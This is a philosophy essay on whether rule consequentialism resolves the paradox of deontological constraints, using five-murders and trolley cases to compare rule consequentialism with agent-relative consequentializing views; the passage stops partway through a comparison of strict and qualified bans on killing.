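# Whether rule consequentialism dissolves the paradox of deontological constraints

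## What is paradoxical about forbidding one killing that would prevent five?

A deontological constraint is a moral ban on a kind of act that holds, at least sometimes, even when breaking the ban once would prevent several other breaches. The usual example is the ban on killing an innocent person. Most people accept some constraints. But someone who obeys the ban on killing may have to let more killings happen than someone who breaks it, so since the 1970s philosophers have asked whether such a ban can be rational. They call this difficulty the paradox of deontology. One answer comes from rule consequentialism, the view that an act is wrong if the best moral code forbids it, where the best code is the one whose general acceptance would have the best expected consequences.

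The difficulty is easiest to see in a case where five people are each about to murder a different innocent victim. An agent can stop all five murders, but only by killing a sixth innocent person, who threatens nobody. The five victims die if the agent refuses, and only the sixth person dies if the agent goes ahead. The essay *The Cost of Constraints* (2021) takes this pair of outcomes from the philosopher Kieran Setiya and does not explain how the one death would prevent the others.

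*The Paradox of Deontology* (Bruns 2021) gives a version in which the link is plain. A villain has tied five strangers to a track, sent a trolley towards them and fled. Only the body of a sixth stranger, pushed off a footbridge, would stop the trolley. In versions where other people will kill unless the agent does, it is natural to protest that those people could simply refrain. That protest doesn't apply here, because the villain has already sent the trolley and fled.

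Many people judge that the agent must not kill the sixth person. The paradox lies in saying why.

### What makes a ban a constraint

Scheffler (1982), in *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, called such a ban an agent-centred restriction. He defined this as a restriction that it is at least sometimes wrong to violate, even when doing so would prevent a larger number of equally serious violations of the same restriction, or other things just as bad, and would make no other moral difference.

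The words "at least sometimes" include people who are not absolutists. In Scheffler's caricature, an absolutist would not violate the restriction even to prevent a genocide, while someone at the lenient end would commit one violation to prevent twenty but not to prevent three. Both believe in agent-centred restrictions. Rawling, in *Deontology*, calls the less rigid version a threshold constraint, since it can be violated once enough lives are at stake (thousands, in his example). Five is chosen to be low enough that the case troubles nearly everyone who believes in constraints, but the number could be lower. Hurley (2013), in *Paradox of Deontology*, needs only one violation that would prevent two, and the violation can be a lie or an injury instead of a killing.

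The condition that there is "no other moral difference" excludes considerations that would settle the matter too easily. Nobody will copy the agent, no panic will follow, and the agent knows for certain what the five murderers will do. Scheffler grants that real situations are hardly ever like this. But the condition favours neither side. It only ensures that believers in constraints and their opponents really do disagree about the case.

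The phrase "or other things just as bad" extends the definition beyond the troublesome case. In a later essay, *Agent-Centred Restrictions, Rationality, and the Virtues*, Scheffler left it out and spoke only of violations that would reduce the total number of violations of the same restriction. The narrower wording is more useful here, so "minimising case" will mean a situation in which breaching a constraint once would prevent several breaches of it, with nothing else at stake.

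Killing one person to save five from disease is not a minimising case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) gives the standard example of a surgeon with five patients who will die without new organs. The surgeon could save all five by killing a sixth, healthy patient and sharing out that patient's organs. Most people think the surgeon may not operate, and someone who cares only about outcomes can agree by holding that a killing is a worse outcome than a death from natural causes. If a death from disease counts as 1 unit of badness and a killing as *k* units, operating brings about *k* and refusing allows 5, so refusing is better whenever *k* is greater than 5.

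That reply fails in the five-murders case, where the comparison is *k* against 5*k*, and no positive value of *k*, however large, makes one killing worse than five. Bruns turns the surgeon's case into a minimising case of this kind by adding a colleague who will otherwise kill two other patients for their organs. Rawling does the same with a riot. If killing an innocent person would calm a mob and save many lives, a consequentialist may well say that the killing is so bad that it would be wrong. The disagreement with the deontologist appears only when one such killing is the sole way to stop many other people from killing innocents to quell riots.

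### The argument, step by step

Robert Nozick gave the paradox its familiar form in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), by contrasting two ways of caring about people's rights. One is to do whatever leaves the fewest violations of rights. Nozick called this a "utilitarianism of rights", after the theory that tells people to maximise happiness. The other is to treat rights as limits on how anyone may pursue any goal, including the goal of fewer violations. He called these limits side constraints. For example, someone whose goal is less lying in the world would tell one lie to prevent five, but someone who treats the ban on lying as a limit would not.

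Nozick favoured side constraints, but he saw what was odd about them and asked, "If nonviolation of C is so important, shouldn't that be the goal?" We can state the oddity as an argument about the five-murders case.

1. Killing an innocent person is morally objectionable, at least in the sense that it would be preferable for no such killing to happen.
2. If one option is certain to leave fewer objectionable acts than another, and nothing else is at stake, it is rational to choose it.
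3. If the agent kills the sixth person, one such killing happens. If the agent refuses, five happen.
4. So it is rational for the agent to kill the sixth person.
5. Yet the constraint forbids the agent to do so.

The second step is a case of what Scheffler calls maximising rationality, the principle that, other things being equal, it is rational to choose the option that better achieves a worthwhile goal. People reason this way when they pick the quicker route to work, whether or not they are consequentialists. Scheffler thinks this is why the paradox bothers people who have no sympathy for consequentialism.

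A defender of constraints might try to reject the first step, as Philippa Foot nearly did. She argued that, outside consequentialist theory, calling one overall state of affairs better than another has no clear meaning when someone could reach the supposedly better one only by injustice. Scheffler replied that the paradox does not depend on ranking states of affairs. We need only count acts and grant that it would be preferable if nobody committed them. This is a modest assumption, and anyone who denies it will struggle to say what is wrong with murder in the ordinary case.

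There is a subtler gap between the first step and the second, because preferring that *no* killings happen is different from preferring that *fewer* happen. Bruns, developing an objection by Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, illustrates the difference with the children's game Operation, in which a player who touches the metal edge loses, no matter how many more touches follow. If the aim is a world without killing, the agent in the five-murders case fails to achieve it whether or not she kills the one.

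This is a fair point about Scheffler's wording, but it does not remove the paradox. A city that cannot end murder still has a reason to halve it. Bruns himself repairs the argument by restating it in terms of reasons. The agent has a reason not to kill and reasons to prevent killings, since each prevented killing spares a victim. People ought to do what they have most reason to do, and five reasons of the same kind seem to outweigh one. A defender of the constraint then has to explain why they do not.

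Some philosophers accept the argument and give up the constraint. Their position is consistent, but it is harder to accept than it seems when the only example is killing. Bruns suspects that people who would accept one killing to prevent several would be less willing to accept one rape or one enslavement on the same terms. Scheffler seems right that many people's strong feelings about a ban are a good reason to look for its rationale, but do not supply one.

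### Why the badness of killing is no answer

The obvious rationale for the constraint is that killing is a terrible thing to do to someone. Nozick appears to give this type of answer when he says that individuals are inviolable, and are ends and not merely means. Scheffler replies that everyone in the case is inviolable in that sense, and that somebody will be violated whatever the agent does. If it is bad for a murderer to use a person as a means, it is at least as bad for five murderers to use five people that way.

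He then generalises the reply: whichever feature of killing someone picks out as bad, its badness is also a reason to want fewer killings. If killing is bad because of what the victim suffers, five victims will suffer it. If it is bad because one human being does something dreadful to another, five human beings are about to do that. And if it is bad because it corrupts the relationship between killer and victim, the five killings will corrupt five relationships.

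Bruns calls this the rationality puzzle and thinks it is only half of the paradox. To answer it, a defender of the constraint has to name something the agent would not promote by killing the sixth person. One common answer is that each agent has a special responsibility for what he or she does. Another, which the philosopher Frances Kamm has argued for, is that people have a higher moral status if nobody may kill them even to prevent more killings. Permission to kill the sixth person would take that status away from everyone, including the five intended victims. On either account, refusing to kill is no longer plainly irrational, because the aim is no longer to reduce the number of killings.

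The second half of the paradox, which Bruns calls the value puzzle, is why the agent's record, or the high status of persons in general, should matter more than the lives of five people about to be murdered. Caring about one's own part in events while five murders go ahead looks self-absorbed. Caring about everyone's inviolability looks strange when the result is that murderers actually violate more people. Whatever the defender of constraints names to answer the rationality puzzle must be important enough to justify leaving five people to their murderers. Otherwise, the number of killings is again what matters, and the rationality puzzle returns.

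Bruns thinks earlier solutions are disappointing because they address only the rationality puzzle. He may be too hard on some of them, but treating that puzzle separately is useful because an answer can be consistent without being one a decent person could accept.

Another case, which Bruns takes from Kamm, shows that the appeal to personal responsibility explains little by itself. An agent has planted a bomb in a mall and now repents. The bomb will kill five strangers unless the agent pushes a sixth onto it. The agent will be the killer either way, so concern for one's own record seems to favour killing one over killing five. Yet a ban on killing, as philosophers commonly understand constraints, forbids pushing the sixth.

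### Acts, rules and two kinds of value

Whether any theory can solve both puzzles depends partly on the kind of value it starts from. If value is agent-neutral, the ranking of outcomes is the same for everyone. So if one killing is better than five in this sense, the agent, a bystander and someone reading about it years later all have reason to want the outcome with one. If value is agent-relative, the ranking differs from person to person. The agent might rank an outcome in which he kills one person below an outcome in which others kill five, while the bystander ranks them the other way round. Some philosophers use agent-relative value to defend constraints, as an alternative to rule consequentialism.

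Act consequentialism is the view that an act is right only if no available alternative has better consequences. The standard form that Scheffler describes ranks outcomes from an impersonal point of view and requires agents always to bring about the highest-ranked outcome available to them. The outcome includes the act itself, so an act consequentialist can count the agent's killing as very bad, but only as one killing against five. If the outcome with one killing ranks above the outcome with five, the agent in the five-murders case must kill. Scheffler finds the underlying idea, that it is always permissible to do what would be best overall, "deeply plausible-sounding".

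Few act consequentialists want people to calculate in this way. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) explains, they nearly always recommend that people decide by familiar rules, such as the rule against harming the innocent, because people lack information, are biased in their own favour and are bad at calculating. But they use such rules to guide decisions, not to determine which acts are wrong. On their view, an agent who followed the rule against harming the innocent in the five-murders case would act sensibly, perhaps admirably, but still wrongly.

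A full rule consequentialist goes further and uses the rules to determine which acts are wrong. On Brad Hooker's version, which matters most here, an act is wrong if the ideal code forbids it. The ideal code is the set of rules that would have the greatest expected value if the overwhelming majority of each new generation internalised it.

People who internalise a rule believe in it, are motivated to follow it, and are disposed to feel guilt when they break it and resentment when others do, which is more than merely obeying it. Internalisation therefore has effects beyond people's actions, such as the reassurance of living among others who hold the rule.

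The "overwhelming majority" is about nine people in ten. The rest may hold other rules or none, so the ideal code has to suit a world that still contains murderers. "Each new generation" means children who have not yet learned any moral code. The effort of teaching them counts against the code, but the effort of talking adults out of old prejudices does not.

Expected value is an average weighted by probability. If a code has a 90 per cent chance of producing 100 units of good and a 10 per cent chance of producing 50 units of harm, its expected value is 90 minus 5, or 85. The available evidence must support the probabilities. Nobody can calculate this exactly for a whole moral code, and the estimates will often be impressionistic, according to the encyclopedia entry.

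In rule consequentialism, all value can be agent-neutral. One killing can be better than five from everyone's point of view, including the agent's, and killing one person to prevent the five killings can still be wrong, provided that the ideal code forbids it. This makes the theory an interesting reply to the paradox, but Scheffler sets it aside. In his notes, he allows that some rule consequentialists might call the killing wrong, depending on the details of the case, and then says that he will discuss only act consequentialism.

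He later said that a fully satisfying defence of constraints would show either that they only appear to clash with maximising rationality, or that they express another form of rationality that also has a place in people's lives. Rule consequentialism looks like an attempt at the first, because it still maximises but applies this to the choice of a code instead of the choice of acts.

### Three tests for a solution

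Whether the move succeeds depends on three things.

1. *The theory forbids the killing.* It has to do so in the five-murders case as described, where nobody will find out and no panic will follow. A theory that condemns the killing only because this particular killing would have bad side effects has changed the example.
2. *It gives a credible reason why.* A bare list of prohibitions would pass the first test and explain nothing. The agent should be able to offer the reason to the families of the five victims without embarrassment, which is roughly what Bruns's value puzzle asks for.
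3. *The same puzzle does not return in another place.* Suppose that the killing is wrong because of the good that a shared ban on killing does. Someone can then ask why the agent should not break the ban once, if that would stop five other people from breaking it.

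## How does rule consequentialism forbid the killing without agent-relative value?

A rule consequentialist reaches a verdict on the five-murders case in four steps.

1. *Rank outcomes neutrally.* Everyone uses the same ranking, in which a killing is equally bad whoever commits it.
2. *Score each moral code.* A code's score is the expected value of its internalisation.
3. *Select the code with the highest score.* This is the ideal code.
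4. *Judge acts by that code.* An act is wrong if the ideal code forbids it.

The ranking in the first step can use a measure of value other than total happiness. In Hooker's formula, as set out in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Ideal Code, Real World*, value consists of well-being with some priority for the worst off, so a benefit counts for more if it goes to someone who is badly off. Hooker (2020), in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, points out that such a ranking is still agent-neutral. The badly off get the extra weight whether or not the person doing the ranking is one of them.

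Let V(w) be the agent-neutral value of w, one way the world might go, and let P(w | C) be the probability of w if most people internalise code C. The score of C is the sum of P(w | C) × V(w) over every possible w. Rule consequentialism then judges an act only by whether the highest-scoring code forbids it, not by the value of that act's outcome.

Suppose there are only two possible codes, one that bans killing innocent people and one that permits it whenever it will leave fewer killings overall. Over a generation, people would use the permission correctly 100 times, each time killing one person to save five, for a net gain of 400 lives. They would also use it 500 times by mistake or in bad faith, killing one person each time and saving nobody. Fear of one another would do as much harm as another 200 deaths. Overall, the permissive code would be worse than the ban by the equivalent of 300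 deaths, so the ideal code includes the ban.

In each of the 100 cases where killing really would save five, refusing to kill means a net loss of four lives. A rule consequentialist accepts this and has already counted it among the 400 lives that the ban gives up. If killing in one of these cases would save eight people instead of five, the permissive code would gain three more lives but still do worse than the ban overall, so the killing would still be wrong. An act consequentialist looks only at the one case, where killing saves a net four lives, or seven if there are eight people to save. These figures are invented, and whether real ones would favour a ban with no exception for minimising cases is a further question.

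Results can still affect the verdict if a rule in the code mentions them. Hooker's code has a prevent-disaster rule, which requires people to consider how much harm is at stake, but the harm then counts because of the rule. Derek Parfit's later moral theory, on which people ought to follow the principles that everyone could rationally will everyone to accept, has the same two levels. Hooker (2021), in *Parfit's Final Arguments in Normative Ethics*, notes that in both theories the basic test applies to rules and not directly to acts.

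### One value, many aims

The ban on killing is nevertheless agent-relative in the sense that it gives different agents different aims. In *Agent-Relativity and the Foundations of Moral Theory*, Hammerton (2017) contrasts the rule that each agent must not kill innocent people with the rule that each agent must minimise the killing of innocent people. Parfit would distinguish them by asking whether a rule gives everyone the same ultimate aim. The rule to minimise killing does, since everyone is to aim at a world with as few killings as possible. The ban gives Mary the aim that Mary not kill and Sally the aim that Sally not kill.

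There is also a formal test, which David McNaughton and Piers Rawling devised and Hammerton revises. Roughly, the test is to write the rule as "every person x must ensure that ..." and check whether x must appear again after "that". It must for the ban, since x must ensure that *x* does not kill, but not for the minimising rule, which requires x to ensure that there are as few killings as possible, no matter whose they are.

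A neutral ranking of outcomes can support a rule that gives people different aims. For example, everyone may want all children to thrive, and the best way to achieve this may be for each parent to look after their own. C. D. Broad described a view of this kind in a 1942 passage that Hammerton quotes. On that view, everyone should ultimately aim at the same state of affairs, and their more immediate aims may differ only to the extent that this is the best way to achieve it in practice. Rule consequentialism goes further, since it requires people to keep to their separate aims even when abandoning them would plainly serve the shared end better. Its critics have strongly questioned whether it can do so coherently.

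An argument by Campbell Brown, reported in Nair's *A Fault Line in Ethical Theory*, shows that a consequentialist cannot get the same result by applying a neutral ranking directly to acts. Suppose that Mary can stop Sally from committing a murder by committing one herself, and that Sally can stop Mary in the same way. Ordinary morality forbids both murders. But an act consequentialist says that an act is right if its outcome is no worse than the alternative, and no single ranking of the two possible outcomes forbids both murders. If the outcome in which Mary murders is better, Mary may murder. If the outcome in which Sally murders is better, Sally may. If the outcomes are equally good, both may.

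Nair observes that, because the two outcomes may be equally good, the argument does not show morality forbidding a strictly better outcome, which is what happens in the five-murders case. But it still isolates the difficulty well. A rule consequentialist can say that the two outcomes are equally bad and that both murders are wrong, because whether an act is wrong depends on a comparison between codes.

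### Reasons that come from rules

Rule consequentialists also need to answer Bruns's version of the paradox, in which five reasons to prevent killings seem to outweigh one reason not to kill. Woodard's *Reasons for Rule Consequentialists* (2022) contains ideas that could be used to build an answer, although its main examples concern promises.

Woodard imagines a series of cases in which you have promised to celebrate a friend's birthday and can prevent some harm only by breaking the promise. The harm is tiny in the first case and disastrous in the last. It seems that you should keep the promise in the first case and break it in the last, but that in every case you have *some* reason to keep it and *some* reason to prevent the harm. As the harm grows, the reason to prevent it comes to outweigh the reason to keep the promise.

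A rule consequentialist will want to trace these reasons to rules in the ideal code, but it would be a mistake to assign each rule a separate reason. If the prevent-disaster rule gave people a reason to prevent disasters that was distinct from the reason to prevent smaller harms, one kind of reason would replace another at the point in the series where breaking the promise becomes permissible. Woodard finds it more plausible that a single reason to prevent harm applies throughout the series and eventually prevails.

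He therefore separates rules that specify reasons from rules that serve other functions. "Keep promises" specifies a reason, as long as nothing more basic in the code explains why people should keep them. "Prevent disasters" does not, because a general reason to prevent harm already explains it. This rule instead identifies when that general reason overrides the others.

In the five-murders case, the ban on killing specifies a reason against the act, which is that it would kill an innocent person. A rule about preventing harm specifies a reason in its favour, which is that it would save five people. The code also settles the relative strength of these reasons. Counting five reasons against one is therefore a mistake, because the reason not to kill is not simply one more reason to keep the number of killings down. For this answer to work, the code must make the reason against killing strong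 enough to prevail when five lives are at stake. Woodard's general condition is that there is a constraint only if reasons to improve the outcome do not *always* outweigh the reason that the rule specifies.

He then compares rule consequentialism with act consequentialism and finds an advantage in each. Act consequentialists can make the attractive claim that every reason for action is a reason to make the world better. The rule consequentialist's equivalent, that every reason comes from a rule in the ideal code, is less compelling in the abstract. But act consequentialists have to treat values and their relative importance as basic, while rule consequentialists try to explain the rules and how they interact.

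Woodard thinks rule consequentialism is "in a much better position" than act consequentialism to explain constraints, which could be a reason to prefer it. To explain a constraint against promise-breaking, an act consequentialist must say that your breaking a promise now is worse, so far as your reasons are concerned, than someone else's breaking one or your breaking one at another time. Woodard calls such claims about value "highly implausible". He adds that his comparison covers only a few considerations and is not decisive, and that anyone who doesn't want to explain constraints may reasonably prefer act consequentialism.

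### Ranking outcomes differently for each agent

Several philosophers accept the claims about value that Woodard rejects. Their strategy, called consequentializing, keeps the principle that people may always bring about the best outcome but changes the ranking of outcomes so that the principle implies the constraint. No single ranking does this for both Mary and Sally, so each has her own, in which murders she commits count as especially bad. Nair traces this family of theories to the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen.

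Portmore (2021) gives a detailed defence in *Consequentializing Constraints*. On his view, an act is permissible if and only if no available alternative has a prospect the agent ought to prefer. An act's prospect is the set of ways the world might go if the agent did it, each with its probability. People ought to want fewer murders overall, but give more weight to not committing one themselves.

Portmore's case for this begins with the premise that every intentional action aims at some end, even if the end is only to perform the action, as when someone runs for the sake of running. It would be odd to forbid people to do what best achieves the ends they ought to have. So if Mary ought not to murder, there must be some end that she serves by refusing. Once we identify that end, the constraint no longer conflicts with the idea that rational people choose the option that best achieves their goals.

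Portmore also claims that the view is simpler than Nozick's theory of side constraints. Someone who rightly breaks a small promise to save a life should still regret breaking it, which makes sense if keeping promises is an end the person ought to have. Nozick's followers should therefore accept such ends too, and Portmore argues that the ends then make side constraints superfluous. Such ends also handle unclear cases better. If Lupe was so drunk that there is no fact about whether she made a promise, a flat ban on promise-breaking gives no definite verdict on her, but an end that she should weigh against others still can.

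One objection is that an agent who ranks outcomes in this way cares too much about avoiding wrongdoing herself. Portmore replies with a version of the theory he calls Kantsequentialism. It holds that the respect everyone owes to persons requires people to adopt the end of never treating anyone as a mere means. Roughly, to treat someone as a mere means is to use them for a purpose without their consent, when they could reasonably refuse it. The ranking thus depends on the victim's status rather than on the agent's wish to avoid doing wrong.

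One of Portmore's examples supports this. You have given Valentino two cubic centimetres of a slow poison, and Yasmin has given one each to Vladimir and Vasily. You then receive two cubic centimetres of antidote, enough to save either Valentino or the other two. An agent who cared most about not being a murderer would save Valentino. Portmore's theory can require you to save the other two, because you have already used Valentino as a mere means and giving him the antidote would not change that.

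Muñoz (2020), in *The Rejection of Consequentializing*, doubts that anyone who takes this route still has a reason to be a consequentialist. People are drawn to consequentialism by the idea that it cannot be wrong to produce the best outcome. Muñoz argues that this idea is compelling only if acting is nothing more than producing outcomes, since otherwise something besides the outcome could make an act wrong. People who consequentialize have to deny that acting is only producing outcomes.

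Muñoz imagines a villain who can make people disappear by willing it. In one situation, five people will disappear unless he makes a sixth disappear, and he does. In another, all six are about to disappear, and he can save either the five or the one. He saves the five. His act has the same consequences both times, but in the first situation he kills someone and in the second he lets someone die. If the killing is worse, something other than its consequences must make it worse. But then a person's right not to be killed could count against the act directly, and there is no longer any need to express everything as a ranking of outcomes.

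This seems to me a serious problem for Kantsequentialism in particular.

If the respect Mary owes her victim is what ultimately counts against the murder, it is unclear why that respect has to count through a ranking of prospects. Portmore can answer that the ranking is still useful because it shows how to weigh respect against other ends and against risk. That supports using the ranking, but it is a weaker point than the claim that only outcomes could matter.

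Muñoz restricts the argument to act consequentialism. A rule consequentialist escapes it by not assigning killing any special badness in the ranking. But a rule consequentialist also gives up the idea that producing the best outcome is never wrong, and so needs another ground for the theory. Hooker relies mainly on reflective equilibrium, the method of testing a theory by how well it fits and explains considered moral convictions.

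Schuessler (2020) argues in *Why deontologists should reject agent-relative value and embrace agent-relative accountability* that agent-relative value gives a false account of why constraints hold. People who think lying is wrong think they are answerable for their own lies and much less so for other people's. They do not usually think their own truthfulness is more valuable than anyone else's. A theory that gets the right verdicts from agent-relative value is like Ptolemy's astronomy, which for centuries predicted the planets' positions as well as its sun-centred rival but explained them less well. Schuessler also thinks that appealing to agent-relative value invites the charge of undue concern with one's own purity.

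His alternative keeps value agent-neutral but divides responsibility for it among agents. He compares moral agents to managers in a firm, each responsible for one account. The money belongs to the firm and is worth the same in every account, but no manager may run up losses in her own account to prevent larger losses in a colleague's. If each murder has a disvalue of *v*, the agent in the five-murders case enters −*v* in her account by killing the sixth person. If she refuses, the loss of 5*v* goes into the murderers' accounts. She is still responsible if she fails to try permissible means of stopping the murderers, such as warning or persuading them.

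This is close to rule consequentialism, especially because Schuessler defends the system of separate accounts as the best one overall. But he thinks it is best largely because it protects and expresses human freedom and dignity. He also suggests that breaking its rules could never make the world morally better, whereas a rule consequentialist accepts that it sometimes would.

### Killing one person to avoid killing five later

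Agent-relative value has a further difficulty in cases like Kamm's repentant bomber, where the agent can prevent their own killings only by killing someone else. In Muñoz's version, Redemption Footbridge, you have started a trolley towards five people and can stop it only by pushing a large man off a bridge to his death. A ranking that only counts your own murders favours pushing him. Muñoz says that to forbid pushing him, a consequentializer must make the badness of killing relative to the time as well as the agent, so that a murder you commit now is worse than those you have already set in motion.

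Portmore thinks he can avoid this because someone who has planted a bomb or started a trolley has already treated the five as mere means, whether or not they die. The sixth is the only person the agent can still avoid treating that way, so an agent who aims to treat as few people as possible as mere means should leave the sixth alone. The reply works, but only if we agree that the wrong to the five was complete before anything happened to them.

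Rule consequentialism does not need this extra step. Its ban on killing applies to each person at each moment, so it forbade you to start the trolley and now forbids you to push the man. It does not require you to minimise the number of people you kill over your lifetime. The argument for the ban is the same as before, except that the alternative code now permits wrongdoers to kill bystanders to limit the damage from their own crimes. Bystanders would have as much to fear from this permission as from a permission to limit the damage from other people's crimes, and we would have little reason to trust wrongdoers' judgement. If the ideal code bans killing to prevent other people's murders, it very probably bans this too. Each life has the same value throughout, whoever the killer is and whenever the killing happens.

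In another version, you will murder five people next month unless you murder one today. Schuessler replies that a responsible agent has the better option of murdering nobody at all. Portmore says much the same about cases in which the agent could refrain on every occasion. If madness or a drug will make the later killings unavoidable, Schuessler holds that you will not be accountable for them. A rule consequentialist can add that a permission to kill now based on a prediction of one's own future crimes would be very easy to abuse, and that people who fear what they will do can usually ask someone to restrain them.

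Portmore would permit one murder if it were the only way to prevent enough others. He sets the threshold lower for the agent's own future murders (he mentions dozens) than for murders by other people (hundreds). Both thresholds are above five, so he would still forbid one murder to prevent five. Rule consequentialism could also allow different thresholds, but only if a code containing them had better expected results. It is hard to see what people in general would gain from being more willing to kill to prevent their own future murders than to prevent murders by strangers.

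Promises may seem to support Portmore's view. Suppose Joe has promised to help Mark, Bill and Frank move house, but can help only Mark or both Bill and Frank. It seems that he should break his promise to Mark to keep the other two. But it also seems that he should not break it so that David, another helper, can keep David's own promises to Bill and Frank. Portmore takes this as evidence that people should minimise their own promise-breaking and give this priority over minimising other people's.

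But the two situations also differ in whether Joe can avoid breaking a promise. When all three promises are his, he will break at least one whatever he does, so a rule against promise-breaking can't settle the matter alone. The code needs some way to decide between the promises, and it is sensible to disappoint one person instead of two. When two of the promises are David's, Joe can follow the rule by keeping his own. A rule consequentialist can therefore accept both judgements without saying that a broken promise is worse because Joe is the one who breaks it.

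### Explaining agent-relativity or assuming it

If both approaches can account for the constraint, something else has to decide between them. Hooker appeals to parsimony. He says that a theory assumes its postulates without explaining them, so if two theories fit our moral convictions equally well, the one that needs fewer postulates explains more. Theories that build agent-relativity into their foundations, or that treat some kinds of act as intrinsically bad, start with extra postulates. Rule consequentialism starts with agent-neutral value and tries to derive the rest.

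Defenders of agent-relative value can reply that it is not an arbitrary postulate, because it seems real. Portmore, for instance, thinks he ought to prefer his daughter's rescue to a stranger's, even if the stranger's rescue would be slightly better impersonally. Hammerton argues that common-sense morality already tells people to maximise certain things in an agent-relative way, and is therefore committed to agent-relative value. Hooker answers that even if agent-relative value did seem real, parsimony would be decisive between theories that match our convictions about equally well. He also denies that it seems real in the relevant cases. One person's doing something bad does not seem to him to have more disvalue than two other people's each doing something equally bad.

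One can agree with Portmore about the daughter and with Hooker about the killing. Special concern for one's child is familiar, and its object is easy to understand. It is much harder to believe that anyone, before needing the claim to save a theory, thought one murder was worse, relative to the murderer, than five murders by other people.

But parsimony alone does not settle the dispute. Hooker's argument works only if a simpler theory matches our convictions, and he says in the 2020 chapter that he does not have room to show that one does. If the ideal code permitted the killing in the five-murders case, rule consequentialism would not explain the constraint. Portmore also claims simplicity for his own view, but his argument compares it with Nozick's side constraints and is less persuasive against rule consequentialism. He has to say how much more weight people should give to murders they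 commit than to murders others commit, while a rule consequentialist can at least try to work out how strict the ban should be by comparing the effects of stricter and looser bans.

Hooker uses a similar argument against a theory that Parfit explored in his last book. On this theory, acts such as deceiving, coercing and promise-breaking are bad in themselves, but equally bad whoever does them. The theory needs no agent-relative value, but it needs a separate postulate for each kind of act and still has trouble with minimising cases. Parfit suggested that if someone threatens to have many people killed unless we kill a few, giving in would be wrong because it would encourage more threats. That explanation relies on a side effect that the five-murders case excludes.

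A sceptic may suspect that rule consequentialism has only moved agent-relativity from the values into the rules. *Rule Consequentialism is a Rubber Duck* (Howard-Snyder 1993) argues that the theory is no more a kind of consequentialism than a rubber duck is a kind of duck. The label matters little here, but if the theory simply assumed the agent-relative ban, it would have no advantage over Portmore's.

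The reply is that the ban is a conclusion drawn from facts about people, which we can check by changing those facts. Suppose some creatures never misjudge a minimising case, never lie about one and don't fear one another. In the invented sums above, the 500 wrongful killings and the harm equivalent to 200 deaths would disappear, and the permissive code would be better by 400 lives. A rule consequentialist would then have to say that these creatures may kill one to save five. A consequentializer who holds that one's own murders are worse relative to oneself would have no reason to change the ranking, since it never depended on error or fear. So even where the two theories forbid the same acts, only the consequentializer builds agent-relativity into the value of outcomes. The test also shows how far the rule consequentialist's constraint depends on what people are like, which some will find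 unwelcome.

A better version of the suspicion concerns the fourth step of the derivation. The first three steps are neutral, but under the fourth, an act is wrong if the ideal code forbids it. This step does not require people to bring about as much compliance with the code as they can. If it did, the agent in the five-murders case would have to break the ban once to prevent five breaches. Neutral value explains why the best code contains a rule that gives each person a separate aim, but it does not by itself explain why each person should follow the code instead of promoting compliance with it.

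Hooker has more than one way to fill this gap. He takes from Parfit the idea that morality is essentially a collective code, so we should assess the effects of accepting it together. *Rule-consequentialism's essence and rationale* (Hooker 2026) includes among the arguments for the theory the idea that morality is a social practice with a consequentialist purpose. On this view, the purpose belongs to the practice as a whole, and a person takes part by following its rules. A committed act consequentialist will reject this assumption about what morality is, but the assumption does not involve treating a killing as worse because one commits it oneself.

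## Would the best code permit a killing that prevents more killings?

The figures that favoured a ban on killing were invented, and different figures could easily have favoured a permission instead. The two candidates for the ideal code differ in one rule. One contains the strict ban, "Never kill an innocent person." The other contains the qualified ban, "Never kill an innocent person except to prevent more killings of innocent people." The words after "except" are an exception clause, which permits breaking the rule in a stated kind of case. In the five-murders case, only the qualified ban permits the agent to kill the sixth person.

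### If everyone complies

Early rule consequentialists compared codes by asking what would happen if everyone complied with them. The strict ban and the qualified ban do equally well on that test, because nobody would kill an innocent person under either. The qualified ban makes an exception only when somebody else is about to kill, which would never happen if everyone complied.

Podgorski, in *Wouldn't it be Nice?*, makes the same point about pacifism with an example from Parfit. The example compares the rule "never use violence" with the rule "never use violence unless someone else does so first, in which case do X". If everyone complies, the results are the same whatever X is, whether "defend the victims" or "kill as many people as you can".

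If several codes tie for best, the theory needs some way to break the tie, and the options Podgorski considers give different answers in the five-murders case. If an act need only accord with one of the best codes, the agent may either kill the sixth person or refuse. If the best codes must all agree, the theory gives no answer. If people should follow whichever of the tied rules works best in the case at hand, the agent should kill, and the theory in practice becomes act consequentialism.

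Hooker breaks ties in favour of the code closest to conventional morality, because he thinks unfamiliar codes are more likely to have bad effects that nobody foresaw. This would presumably select the strict ban. But convention would then settle a question that the theory says consequences should settle, and Podgorski points out that a society whose conventional rule for responding to violence was savage would have to keep that rule.

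The tie also depends on what it means for everyone to comply. Suppose five people would each commit a murder if nobody stopped them, and an agent stops them by killing a sixth, innocent person. The agent has acted within the qualified ban and the five have murdered nobody, so everyone has complied even though an innocent person is dead. The two codes have exactly the same results only if we also suppose that people would have complied without anyone stopping them.

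In *Measuring the Consequences of Rules*, Smith describes a similar gap in rules about pollution. Three industrialists share a river, which stays healthy as long as no more than one of them discharges waste into it. Their code tells each to burn the waste if exactly one of the others is discharging, and otherwise to discharge it, which is cheaper. All three follow the code if they all discharge, which makes the river filthy, but also if one discharges and two burn, which keeps it healthy. Smith concludes that codes containing such conditional rules may have no definite value.

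One could break the tie between the two bans by comparing how much effort they take to teach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on rule consequentialism observes that in a world of full compliance, rules about punishment would take effort to learn and bring no benefit. The same is true of the exception clause, so the strict ban would win. But a rule that permits people to defend victims against attackers would lose for the same reason, since nobody in that world needs defending. Few people would accept this argument for the strict ban, because it is equally an argument for pacifism.

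### Why error and fear enter the comparison

The answer changes if some people do not comply with the code. Suppose nine in ten comply and the rest include murderers. Someone who complies with the qualified ban kills only when the killing will prevent more killings, because a person who kills in the mistaken belief that it will do so has broken the rule. Every killing by a complier therefore saves lives on balance, and in a case like the five murders it saves four. So if we look only at what compliers do, the qualified ban is better.

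Most rule consequentialists, including Hooker, now ask instead what would happen if people *accepted* a code, or internalised it. People who accept a rule act on their beliefs about when it applies, and these may be false. Rule consequentialists who compare codes this way can therefore count both mistaken killings and the fear of them against an exception for killings that prevent more killings.

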